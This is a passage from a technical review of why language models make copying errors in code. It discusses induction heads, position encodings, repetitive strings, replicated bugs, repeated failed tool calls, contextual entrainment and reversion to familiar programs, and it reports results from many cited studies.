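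In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested five leading models on such material: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. They set Gemini to a low level of thinking and switched thinking off for DeepSeek and Qwen. One task used strings of two symbols, between 128 and 4,095 tokens long. To create many long repeats, the researchers started with one token and repeatedly replaced the string with two copies of itself separated by a random token, which can turn `0` into `010` and then `0100010`. Other strings were 95% `a` and 5% `b`. In a task closer to programming, the models had to turn 200 to 500 readings from a periodic signal into a Python list.

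All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, although the strings fitted easily into their context windows. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

Wen and colleagues kept every string at 1,000 tokens so that only the repetition varied. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 tokens and then flipped each token with a probability between 2% and 30%. In all three models given this test (GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen), accuracy fell as more blocks stayed intact. Context-based copying would explain this. At a flip rate of 2%, about 20 tokens break the pattern, and a model that copies from the wrong repetition gets most of the others right but misses these. A single miss counts as a failure because all 1,000 tokens must be correct. But a model that continued the regular pattern, or "corrected" the flips as if they were typing errors, would fail at the same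 tokens.

Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models mix two copying algorithms, one based on position, which breaks down on long strings, and one based on context, which breaks down on repetitive ones. For the commercial models, the only evidence is their outputs. The internal evidence comes from a two-layer model with three heads, trained to copy strings of up to 100 tokens. On a string that it copied wrongly, the last head attended to the correct positions but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the string, which could help with locating positions, and some went a fixed distance back, which the researchers read as a sign of induction. They didn't test this reading by disabling any of the heads, and it is uncertain because within a single string the correct source is always the same distance back, whether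 a head finds it by matching or by position.

Their training experiments show more directly that the encoding of positions matters. They trained language models of their own, then fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. Some of the models used an encoding called 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a line number and a column number. If original and copy are on separate lines, corresponding tokens are in the same column or a fixed number of columns apart, regardless of the length. The table gives the percentage of strings copied without error, for two-symbol strings in which one symbol is usually more common:

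| Model size and encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 350 million, 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.4 billion, RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion, 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

The encodings hardly differ within the trained length, but the ordinary models fail almost completely beyond it. Copying in these models is therefore limited by their ability to find the source, not by their ability to reproduce a token once they have found it.

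### Knowing when to stop

A string of one repeated letter is the extreme case. Every place in it looks the same, so a model that copies from the wrong place still writes the right letter, and the only difficulty is stopping at the right point.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on copying strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. Some strings were random, some consisted of long runs of the same letter, averaging about 100 letters each, and some contained only one letter. The models copied random strings almost without error but often failed on the repetitive ones, writing far too much, stopping early or returning nothing. Qwen3.5 gave 112 empty replies, with 69 on single-letter strings, 43 on strings with long runs and none on random strings. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026)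 reports that Qwen3.5 also failed to copy a string of 300 identical characters, writing 79,984 characters in one answer and 224 in another.

Prefix matching can explain why a model writes too much. After the model has written 300 copies of `b`, its last few tokens match nearly every place in the original, and nearly all of those places are followed by another `b`. Only the match at the end is followed by the marker that closes the string. Empty replies are harder to explain with prefix matching, since the model has not yet copied anything that could match the wrong place.

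As an alternative, Guo and colleagues describe position hashing, which finds the source token by its distance from a marker. The first layer records each token's distance from the start of the text it belongs to, either the original or the copy, but stores only the remainders after dividing that distance by several prime numbers. With the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, distance 300 becomes (0, 6, 3, 1) and distance 301 becomes (1, 0, 4, 2). To continue after the 300th copied letter, the second layer attends to the place in the original with the remainders of 301. There it finds the next letter or, if the original has only 300 letters, the end marker, and the model stops. Repetition doesn't affect the search because it doesn't use the letters themselves. The remainders are different for every distance until they start over after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 tokens.

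Guo and colleagues also trained small models on a mixture of random and repetitive strings of up to 2,000 letters. Just below that limit, models with RoPE correctly copied 97% of random strings, 81% of strings with long runs and 26% of strings of one repeated letter, though the last figure varied greatly between training runs. Models with the periodic encoding needed only two layers and copied all three kinds of string without error. They still did well up to 5,000 letters, but at 5,008 their accuracy on random strings was below 1%. The sudden drop just past 5,005 is strong evidence that these models found their place by the remainders, because matching on local context would not fail at that length.

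The paper proves that a model cannot solve the single-letter task if its only information about position is a penalty on attention that stops changing at large distances. After enough identical tokens, adding one more no longer changes the rounded sums inside the model, so the model predicts the same next token as before and, if it completes the copy, cannot stop. The proof does not cover models that use RoPE, so it doesn't explain their failures.

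### Induction heads that use wider context

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads select among competing continuations in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders and presented each order eight times, in random succession, so which token followed a given token depended on the order being shown.

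All three models learned to predict these sequences from the context. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend mainly to successors from the matching order, while those in earlier layers attended to successors from all the orders. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads, picked at random, had little effect.

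This is good causal evidence that models need induction heads to choose among continuations. But it comes from meaningless sequences, which give the model little else to use, and it applies to the induction heads as a group. In code, the model can also use names and syntax, so disabling the same heads could do less damage.

The choice depends on other heads, which Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads. Their output encodes whether the current group of tokens is in the same order as the previous one, and a simple classifier could detect this with over 90% accuracy for several heads. One of them, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, always attended to the preceding token. After the researchers disabled it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token but almost completely lost its preference for those from the right order. Since the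 induction head could still find successors, the disabled head must have supplied more than the identity of the preceding token. Saanum and colleagues suggest that such heads form a chain, with each head passing on information from one token further back.

The experiment doesn't contradict the failures on repetitive strings, because its task requires much less context. For four random orders of eight tokens, the current and previous tokens identify the order in about two thirds of cases, and adding a third token raises this to about 95%. The head that chooses the next line in `reset` needs eight tokens of context, and in a string of repeated blocks it may need dozens.

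The wider context that an induction head uses need not be an unbroken match. In one example, a text mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returns to the Alamo and breaks off at "San". An induction head that had adapted to context in the artificial sequences attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one that had not adapted attended to both about equally. Across 32 prompts of this kind, the adaptive heads again attended more to the right word. A head like this might use a function's name to choose which of two near-identical functions to copy from, even when the lines between the name and the copying point are identical. For these sentences, though, the researchers measured only attention and did not disable the heads.

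### Records with the same format

Long prompts often contain many lines with the same structure, such as configuration entries or rows of test data. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) tested how much such lines interfere with each other in prompts of a fixed length. Each prompt had 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. The model had to answer a question, such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon, and cite the record with the answer.

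Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the records around the right one were unrelated. When all the records followed the template "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y", with a different character in each, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9%, or four errors in 36 valid answers. This was the only statistically significant drop in the experiment, though about a third of Claude's calls had failed for technical reasons. Claude also cited the correct record in only 88.9% of cases, which fits a failure to find the right place. GPT-4.1 got 58 of 60 answers right and cited the correct record every time, so its two errors have some other cause. The third model, Gemma 3 12B, returned only 72 valid answers from 1,840 calls, too few to draw conclusions from.

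Claude made no errors in 32 answers about characters who also shared a surname, and GPT-4.1 made one in 60. A simple matching account would predict more errors in these cases, because a record about Renly Baratheon's castle matches the question about Stannis Baratheon over a longer stretch than a record about somebody from another family does. The difference between four errors and none could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that models copy from the longest match. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name still distinguished the records.

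In another of their experiments, the small model Gemma 3 4B had to find a secret code in a prompt. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 67% when the prompt included one confusable sentence, and to 33% with two. A large drop is unsurprising because the sentences were identical except for the number, so nothing marked the right one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy with one confusable sentence and 33% with two.

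### Errors that a failed match would produce

If a model matches the wrong place, it copies something that occurs in the text, and the passage before the copied text should match what the model has just written. In `reset`, `self.y_max = 0` fits this description, but `self.y_max = 2` does not, because `2` appears nowhere in the function.

The effect of a mistaken token depends on what follows it. In `self.y_max = 0`, the only error is a value from the wrong sibling, and the copy can still end normally. At the start of a line, a mistaken token can make the model continue copying from another part of the function, so that it skips or repeats lines. If the text is repetitive enough, the model may never return to the correct position.

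Models often lose their place when rewriting long texts. Kutomanov analysed more than 5,000 answers by GPT-4o mini, which had to copy texts of random words while replacing certain words according to rules. In 351 answers the model skipped part of the text, in 79 it returned to an earlier passage, in 77 it repeated a line or word hundreds of times, and in 423 the end was missing. Where the model kept its place, it got about 95% of the replacements right. Kutomanov also cites work on translating programs from C to Rust, in which GPT-4o omitted substantial fragments from 1.67% of excerpts under 200 lines but 47.4% of those with about 700 lines.

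When a model loses its place once, an unsuitable comparison can make that error look like many wrong tokens. If a model copies seven lines as 1 2 3 4 2 3 4 5 6 7, a comparison by line number marks lines 5 to 7 as wrong, although the model copied every line correctly and only repeated three. Kutomanov therefore aligned each answer with the original by content before counting errors. With this alignment, at most 16% of the failures in an earlier analysis of the same answers were wrong replacements in the right place.

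A skipped or doubled line does not prove that matching failed. A model could also skip a line because it copies by position and loses count, or because it omits lines that seem unimportant. Where the error occurs helps to distinguish these cases. If matching failed, the model should jump between places preceded by the same text, such as the ends of the `x_min` and `y_min` lines, whereas a model that loses count could jump between unrelated passages. Starting `x_min` at 5 instead of 0 would make the two line endings differ, so jumps between them should become rarer if failed matching is the cause.

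## Copying an earlier version where the new code should differ

A model can track its position in an earlier function correctly and still make an error if the new code should differ from the old. In the two-iterator example, GPT-3.5 built the second iterator from `p1` instead of `p2`, as in the line above. An induction head could have produced `p1`, but so could training data or a head that copies without a match.

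### The prompt or the training data

The example comes from Guo and colleagues' *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, a test of seven models on 546 bugs from the history of open-source Java projects. Each prompt contained the file up to the line before the bug. The researchers compared each model's next line with the faulty line and the programmers' later correction.

GPT-4o wrote the faulty line exactly in 152 cases and the corrected line in 151. In 58 cases its line was similar to one of them, and in 185 it resembled neither. These lines were harder than most. GPT-4, for example, got 12% of them exactly right, compared with 30% of similar lines without a known bug. Across all seven models, 415 of the 1,043 buggy completions (39.8%) matched the old bug exactly. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives this figure as 44.44%.

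Guo and colleagues take exact matches as a sign that a model memorised the code in training. They also ran two of the models on bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which the training data is less likely to contain. The table shows how many of the buggy completions matched the historical bug exactly:

| Model | Older bugs | Newer bugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 152 of 184 (83%) | 117 of 567 (21%) |
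| Gemma-7B | 18 of 120 (15%) | 112 of 577 (19%) |

GPT-4o also wrote the exact correction less often for the newer bugs (11% of all cases, compared with 28% for the older bugs), as one would expect if it had memorised both versions of the older code. The two collections contain different programs, so part of the drop may have other causes. Still, mainly copying from the lines above would not obviously cause such a large drop. Memory is the better explanation for many of GPT-4o's replicated bugs, though not necessarily for Gemma-7B's.

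Copying can also produce an exact match, because programmers sometimes make such mistakes when they duplicate a line and forget to change part of it. In the iterator example, renaming the two shapes throughout the prompt would help to distinguish copying from memory. A model that copies would make the same error under the new name. The renamed prompt would resemble the faulty file less, so a model that had memorised that file should make the error less often. Guo and colleagues did not run this test.

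The example is also not typical of the bugs they found. The second iterator is a variable declaration, and for declarations the models' correct or nearly correct lines outnumbered the buggy ones by 2.62 to 1 on average. For method calls, the buggy lines outnumbered the others by 2.14 to 1.

### Errors already in the context

Two studies from 2023 examined how errors in existing code affect what a model writes next. Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, removed the bodies of 100,000 Python functions from GitHub and had CodeGen models write new ones. They then used a checking tool, Pyflakes, to find errors in both the existing code and the completions. For the model with 2 billion parameters, an error was far more common if the context already contained one of the same type:

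| Type of error | Rate if the context has one | Compared with other contexts | Share of these errors with one in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 26.3% | 7.8 times | 26% |
| Unused variable | 14.1% | 8.5 times | 9% |
| Undefined local variable | 7.0% | 109 times | 1% |
| Formatted string with nothing to fill in | 20.6% | 216 times | 35% |

These figures don't show that the first error caused the second. A Python 2 file may use `xrange`, which Pyflakes reports as undefined because Python 3 removed it. If the model also uses `xrange`, it continues the file consistently, but Pyflakes counts an error in both places. The figures also group errors by type, so the context and the completion may share no wrong tokens. The last column shows that most errors of every type occurred without an earlier one in the context.

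Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, altered the context themselves, so they could measure its effect directly. They took correct solutions to programming problems, replaced one operator with its opposite and cut the program off at a later line. The model had to finish functions like this one, which should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero:

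```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op        # the original has +=
```

With the original operator, the code next checks whether `balance < 0`. Using `-=` gives the balance the wrong sign, so the check has to be `balance > 0`.

CodeGen-2B's completions passed all the tests in 54.9% of cases when the partial program was intact, 3.1% when it contained the altered operator, and 9.3% when the model was given no partial program. Dinh and colleagues also used real mistakes from programming contests. Across four models and both sets of problems, the pass rate after a potential bug was between 0.5% and 4.3%.

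When Dinh and colleagues inspected CodeGen-2B's output, the most common problem, in 90% of the instances, was that the model's usual completion stayed the same after the operator changed. They suspect that the model overlooks small changes or falls back on patterns that are common in its training data. As in the binary-search example, the original program is not in the prompt for an induction head to copy, so these failures are not copied bugs, though they can look like them. The task also makes the pass rate very low, because the altered line stays in the program and the usual completion then gives wrong results.

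Both studies used models that are now several generations old. In Guo and colleagues' later test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reproduced 65 old bugs exactly and produced 76 corrections. But the prompts stopped before the bug, so the test doesn't show how a newer model responds to an error already in the prompt.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

A failed attempt in the context provides a better test of copying because the model can repeat the exact wrong version. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studies this in agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. When a call fails, the surrounding software usually adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. In all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this made the same call more likely, even though the message reported that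 it had failed.

This could happen because the call is now in the context or because of what the message says about it. To separate the two effects, Gumaan also used a neutral reply, which acknowledges the call without reporting success or failure:

effect of presence = log P(call | call and neutral reply) − log P(call | no attempt yet)

effect of failure = log P(call | call and error message) − log P(call | call and neutral reply)

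P is the probability that the model writes the failed call. The two effects add up to the total change. The table gives the averages for three models in a simulated office with twelve tools. The last column shows how often each model would repeat the failed call word for word if it always picked the most likely token. Before the attempt, none of the models would have written that call in any case.

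| Model | Effect of presence (nats) | Effect of failure (nats) | Total (nats) | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | +21.69 | +2.23 | +23.92 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +9.91 | +4.00 | +13.91 | 3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +11.67 | +2.24 | +13.91 | 27% |

Most of the increase comes from the presence of the call alone. Marking the call as failed should have lowered the probability of a repeat but raised it a little further, perhaps because the error message names the tool and the argument again. Gumaan also varied the error message in two of the models. Shortening it or adding a hint about the correct form made no clear difference, but quoting the failed call a second time made the models more likely to repeat it.

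In another of Gumaan's experiments, the failed attempt was a Python function that differed from the correct one by one small mistake, such as a reversed comparison, and the context included the real error output. Including the faulty function in the context raised the log-probability that SmolLM2-360M assigned to that function by 71.02 nats, and marking it as failed lowered the log-probability by only 0.67 nats.

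Much of that increase probably comes from tokens that also appear in the correct function, which are harmless to repeat, so the gap between the wrong and right versions is more informative. In the office tasks, recording the failure raised the log-probability of the correct call by 4.30 nats on average and that of the failed call by 17.38, shifting the gap by about 13 nats towards the failed call. The two calls have the same tokens with the same probabilities until they differ, so the whole shift must arise at or after that point, where an induction head would favour the earlier version.

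But a model can also repeat an error without copying it. Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks, always choosing the most likely token. When the record of failed calls stayed in the context, as usual, 31% of the failed calls were exact repeats of earlier ones. When the software deleted each failed call from the context, the share rose to 80%. Deleting the call restored the context from before the attempt, so the model produced the same call again, even though it had no earlier copy to continue from.

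Replacing the failed call with a short description reduced exact repeats to 16%, although with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Blocking the model from repeating earlier failed calls word for word reduced exact repeats to 8%. Neither measure helped the model solve more tasks. In one task with blocking, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. This also looks like copying, but from another part of the context.

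Gumaan mentions induction heads as part of the models' copying mechanism but did not test any. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and the largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the effect may be much smaller in the models that programmers use today.

### Heads that favour any token in the prompt

An induction head copies a token when the text before that token matches the current text, but a token can also become more likely simply because it is in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a short context before a factual question and measured the logits of possible answers. In one example, the context is the single random word "Promotion" and the question asks what colour mangoes are on the inside. The logit of "Promotion" as the answer rises, although no text before that word in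 the prompt matches the end of the question.

Entrainment appeared in all five models tested. It often made the word from the context 10 to 100 times as likely, though the word's initial probability was usually very low. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so entrainment also depends on meaning.

To find the heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained an on/off switch for each of its 1,024 heads. The training favoured settings that widened the gap between the correct answer and the word from the context while switching off few heads. For questions about capital cities, it selected 36 heads. The table shows average logits on questions that the researchers had kept out of the training:

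| Token | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct capital | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Capital from the context | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |

The context raises the wrong capital's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. Nearly all of the entrainment on such questions therefore depends on these heads. Switching them off had little effect on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation.

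Entrainment did not cause wrong answers here, because the correct capital had the highest logit in all four conditions. Even with the context present and all heads on, its logit was 7.69 above the wrong capital's, which makes it about 2,000 times as likely. Errors are more likely where the lead is small, as on questions about the colour of a fruit's inside, where the correct answer led by only 0.97 on average when the context contained another colour.

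Niu and colleagues' method selected 30 to 110 heads, depending on the kind of question, and the sets overlapped only partly. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) has since identified heads shared across all the kinds of facts it tested. Switching off 2 to 4% of a model's heads reduced entrainment without harming performance. Entrainment was also weaker in larger models across the four model families tested.

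*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports more mixed results for the Cerebras-GPT family. Between the smallest and the largest model, the logit gain for a word from a related sentence fell from 7.06 to 3.90, and for a word from a false statement it fell from 9.69 to 2.30. But the gain rose from 3.02 to 4.61 for irrelevant sentences and from 0.82 to 1.97 for random words. An earlier version of a function is most like a related sentence, so entrainment may cause fewer errors on near-identical code in larger models, though findings about sentences may not carry over to code.

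Entrainment is also a weak explanation when the prompt contains both the right token and the wrong one. In the two-iterator example, both `p1` and `p2` have already appeared, so entrainment should raise both logits, and it is not clear why `p1` would gain more. An induction head, however, would specifically favour `p1`. The stray `K` in *IndustryCode* is a better candidate for entrainment because it has no known match.

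### Removing the cue

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured copying with and without a match. In their test, a token A is followed by B, and the text later ends with A again, which is the cue for an induction head to copy B. The researchers then replaced the earlier A with a different token, C:

| Condition | Sequence |
|---|---|
| With a match | A B … A |
| Without a match | C B … A |

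B stays in the same position and the text still ends with A. A head that relies on prefix matching can no longer find B, but a head that favours tokens just because they are in the prompt still can.

Kukreja and colleagues ran the test on two sets of heads in each of five open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The copying heads were the ten whose output most closely followed the identity of the token they attended to. The researchers chose the induction heads separately, by prefix matching on repeated random tokens. Without a match, the copying heads kept between 7 and 26% of their direct contribution to the logit of B, depending on the model. The induction heads kept between −1 and 4%, where a negative figure means they slightly lowered the logit.

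The result for the induction heads is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected them for prefix matching. The evidence that general copying is separate from induction comes from the copying heads, because prefix matching cannot explain the part of their contribution that remained. These heads also lost 74 to 93% of their contribution, so most of their copying in this test depended on the match. Kukreja and colleagues therefore treat induction and general copying, which they call parroting, as two behaviours that the same head can combine.

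The percentages do not show which heads contribute more to an error. Suppose a copying head's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and an induction head's falls from 5 to 0.15. The copying head keeps 20% of its contribution and the induction head only 3%, but the induction head still adds more to the logit. Kukreja and colleagues calculated these contributions from the heads' outputs and did not disable the heads to see whether the prediction changed.

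A similar change is possible in code. In the file with `total_price`, the first function could read the price in a different way:

```python
def total_price(items):
    return sum(getattr(i, "price") for i in items)

def total_weight(items):
    return sum(i.
```

The first function still returns the same total and still contains `price`, but `price` no longer follows `i.`. If the model predicts `price` much less often than it did with the original function, literal prefix matching was probably the main cause. If it predicts `price` about as often, general copying or a looser match on meaning is more likely.

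Both forms of copying raise the wrong token's logit, but an error can also arise because the right token's logit falls. When Kukreja and colleagues put "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is", the logit of "Berlin" fell by 1.1, although the added sentence names no other capital. They traced part of such drops to heads that attend to the irrelevant text and contribute less from the question. What these heads copied from the irrelevant text had almost no direct effect on the right answer's logit. None of the twenty heads that ranked highest for lowering the right answer's logit in this way belonged to the set they tested for entrainment.

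In four models, the researchers prevented about ten such heads from attending to the added context. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text across four tasks involving maths problems and question answering. They did not test code, where an earlier version of a function is relevant to the new one. An earlier version is more like the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", which has the same form as the question about Germany but a different answer. That sentence raised the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8, so an earlier version in the prompt may support the right token as well as the wrong one.

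## Answering for a familiar program learned in training

When a model answers 2 for the altered binary search, it gives the output of the usual program, which is not in the prompt. Induction heads copy from the prompt, so they cannot produce this answer.

This argument needs some care, because the parts of a wrong answer may well be in the prompt. Yang and colleagues give the example of a function that cuts a piece out of a list:

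```python
def slice(lst, start, end):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(lst)):
        if i > start and i < end:    # the usual version has i >= start
            result.append(lst[i])
    return result

assert slice(lst = [10, 20, 30, 40, 50], start = 2, end = 5) == ??
```

The usual version returns `[30, 40, 50]`, but this one returns `[40, 50]`. The call contains all of these numbers in the same order, so once a model has written `[30,` an induction head would help it continue with `40` and `50`. But the error happens earlier, when the model writes `30` instead of `40` after the opening bracket. The tokens that follow the earlier opening brackets are `]`, `i` and `10`, so a head that matched the bracket would favour one of those rather than `30`.

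### Changing one operator

To measure how often models revert to the usual program, Yang and colleagues needed many pairs of programs that differ in one place. Their software made five kinds of change:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |
| Comparison | `a < b` becomes `a <= b` |
| Logical operator | `a and b` becomes `a or b` |
| Keyword | `continue` becomes `break` |
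| Number | `1` becomes `0` |

The software generated every variant with a single change, ran each one on the test input, and discarded those that crashed or returned the same output as the original. Of the rest, it kept the variant that executed the set of lines most similar to the original's, so that the change would not make the program much easier or harder to follow.

The original programs came from three sources, which should differ in how familiar they are to a model. The first is a set of 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, written by GPT-4o. The second is a set of 100 programs that the researchers sampled at random from their own small language and translated into Python. These have names like `f1` and `a2` and serve no purpose. The third is a set of 374 contest solutions from the programming website LeetCode, about half from before the models' training cutoff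 and half from after.

For an original program P, its changed version P′ and an input x, the researchers measured two rates:

reversion on the changed program = share of answers to P′ that equal P(x)

reversion on the original program = share of answers to P that equal P′(x)

P(x) and P′(x) always differ, so a reverted answer is always wrong. The second rate is a baseline for how often an ordinary mistake happens to match the other program's output. Both rates leave out programs that return true or false, because every wrong answer on those would count as reversion.

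The ten models came out between November 2023 and March 2025. The prompt told them to execute the program exactly as written, even if it was incorrect. The older models also saw a worked example that went through a function step by step, so they did not have to answer at once. The table compares the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, one of the oldest models, with o3-mini, a reasoning model. All figures are percentages.

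| Programs | Model | Correct on original | Correct on changed | Reversion on original | Reversion on changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common list functions | DeepSeek-Coder | 91.7 | 37.3 | 2.3 | 54.0 |
| | o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random programs | DeepSeek-Coder | 45.8 | 45.5 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| | o3-mini | 98.7 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Older contest solutions | DeepSeek-Coder | 46.8 | 24.0 | 10.6 | 29.8 |
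| | o3-mini | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Newer contest solutions | DeepSeek-Coder | 34.5 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| | o3-mini | 99.8 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

On the changed list functions, more than half of DeepSeek-Coder's answers matched what the original would have returned. For functions of about 15 lines, the share was 77%. On the random programs, the model was wrong more than half the time, but about equally often for both versions, and it rarely gave the other version's output. The changes therefore cause errors when the original is familiar, but don't make programs harder in general.

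The same contrast is evidence against copying from the prompt. In both collections, the prompt has one program and one call, so an induction head has much the same text to copy from. If copying produced the reverted answers, they should be common for the random programs too. The comparison is imperfect because the collections also differ in variable names and in how natural the code looks.

A model can give the original program's output for a changed program even if it never saw that exact original in training. On the newer contest solutions, GPT-4o gave the original's output for 8.6% of the changed programs and the changed program's output for 3.7% of the originals. The gap is smaller than on the older solutions, where the rates were 12.2% and 1.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that new solutions contain common programming patterns. If so, a model can follow the pattern instead of the code.

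None of the three reasoning models had a reversion rate above 3.6% on any collection. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, still reverted on 16.0% of the changed list functions.

### Both versions in one prompt

Low reversion could mean that a model follows the code it is given, or that the original and the changed program are equally familiar to it. Yang and colleagues' second experiment helps distinguish these explanations. They put both versions into one prompt without mentioning that one was a modification, and asked the model to choose the program it was more confident about and predict its output. They tested each pair in both orders.

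On the list functions, DeepSeek-Coder 33B chose the original in 83.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 98.1% and o3-mini in 97.4%. On the random programs, all three chose it about half the time. The o3-mini result is the most informative because the model predicted the outputs of both versions almost perfectly, yet still distinguished the familiar program from the changed one. A lack of familiar patterns therefore does not explain why it rarely gave the original program's answer for the changed version.

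The cases in which a model chose the changed program are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B chose it in only about 3% of cases, or roughly 20 answers. It reverted in 69.2% of these, compared with 26.1% when it saw the changed program alone. Some of these answers may be labelling mistakes, where the model worked through the original program but wrote the changed program's letter.

With both versions in the prompt, copying becomes possible again. A model working through the changed program could copy a line from the original and then compute the wrong result. But copying should also cause the reverse error, and on the list functions, models that chose the original gave the changed program's output in at most 5.0% of cases. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B never did. Familiarity from training explains this asymmetry better than copying within the prompt.

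### The same function with new inputs

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) changed only the inputs to the programs. They used CRUXEval, a public benchmark from 2024 with 800 short Python functions, each with a test input. For 684 of the functions, they generated ten new inputs by varying the original. A model that understands a function should do about as well on these as on the original input.

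The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and in the last column the percentage of functions for which a model got all the new inputs right:

| Model | Original input | New inputs | All new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 |

GPT-5.2 lost almost 20 points, while the other models hardly changed. Its errors were concentrated in certain functions. It got all ten new inputs right for 56% of the functions and was right about half the time on the other 44%. If its errors had been spread evenly, it would have got all ten right for only about 10% of the functions (0.796¹⁰).

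Other small changes had a similar effect. GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% after Spiess and colleagues rewrote the code without changing what it does, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and 75.8% after they renamed the variables. Its score also fell to 76.2% on the original functions and inputs when they added instructions to the prompt to pay attention to types and report errors. The model then falsely predicted an error in only about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

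All of these scores lie between 75 and 80%, which suggests that GPT-5.2 could work out roughly that share of the answers and had learned to give many of the others in response to the benchmark's exact wording. An induction head would not help with these learned answers, because the original output is not in the prompt. The evidence for memorised answers is still indirect, because Spiess and colleagues did not report how often a wrong answer to a new input was the output for the original input, which would be the equivalent of reversion.

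The researchers explain part of the pattern differently. They suspect that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 with lower-precision weights, and that this made it less prone to overfitting than GPT-5.2. They didn't test this. It also wouldn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro, a flagship model like GPT-5.2, was the most stable. GPT-5 Nano itself still fell from 97.2% to 87.9% when the code was rewritten.

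Reasoning settings could matter more. Spiess and colleagues used each provider's default settings, did not state how much reasoning these allowed, and told the models to output only the answer. If GPT-5.2 answered immediately by default while the other two models reasoned first, it would do worse wherever it had to work out the result. That could explain the gap between the models on new inputs. But the same default should have applied to the original inputs, where GPT-5.2 scored 99.1%, so this explanation also requires that the model had already learned those answers or that the settings differed between runs. Repeating the test with a fixed amount of reasoning would show how much of the gap remains.

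*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) tested models on the same benchmark, using a prompt that asks the model to simulate the execution. GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on the original code and 87.0% with renamed variables, while Gemini 3 fell from 76.8% to 66.2%. The two studies disagree about which model is sensitive to names, and even about how well the models do on the unchanged benchmark, which is a reason for caution.

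Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also report large drops for rewritten loops, but these may be misleading. On a second benchmark, moving a loop's last pass outside the loop lowered GPT-5.2's score from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%. Such similar scores after the rewrite would make sense if only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop and the rest counted as failures.

The wording of the prompt can also produce wrong answers. Some of Spiess and colleagues' inputs made a function crash, but their original prompt mentioned only ordinary return values. GPT-5.2 named the right error in 14.8% of these cases with that prompt, and in 80.6% after the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors. An answer that looks like the function's usual behaviour may therefore come from how the model interpreted the question.

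### Redefined names

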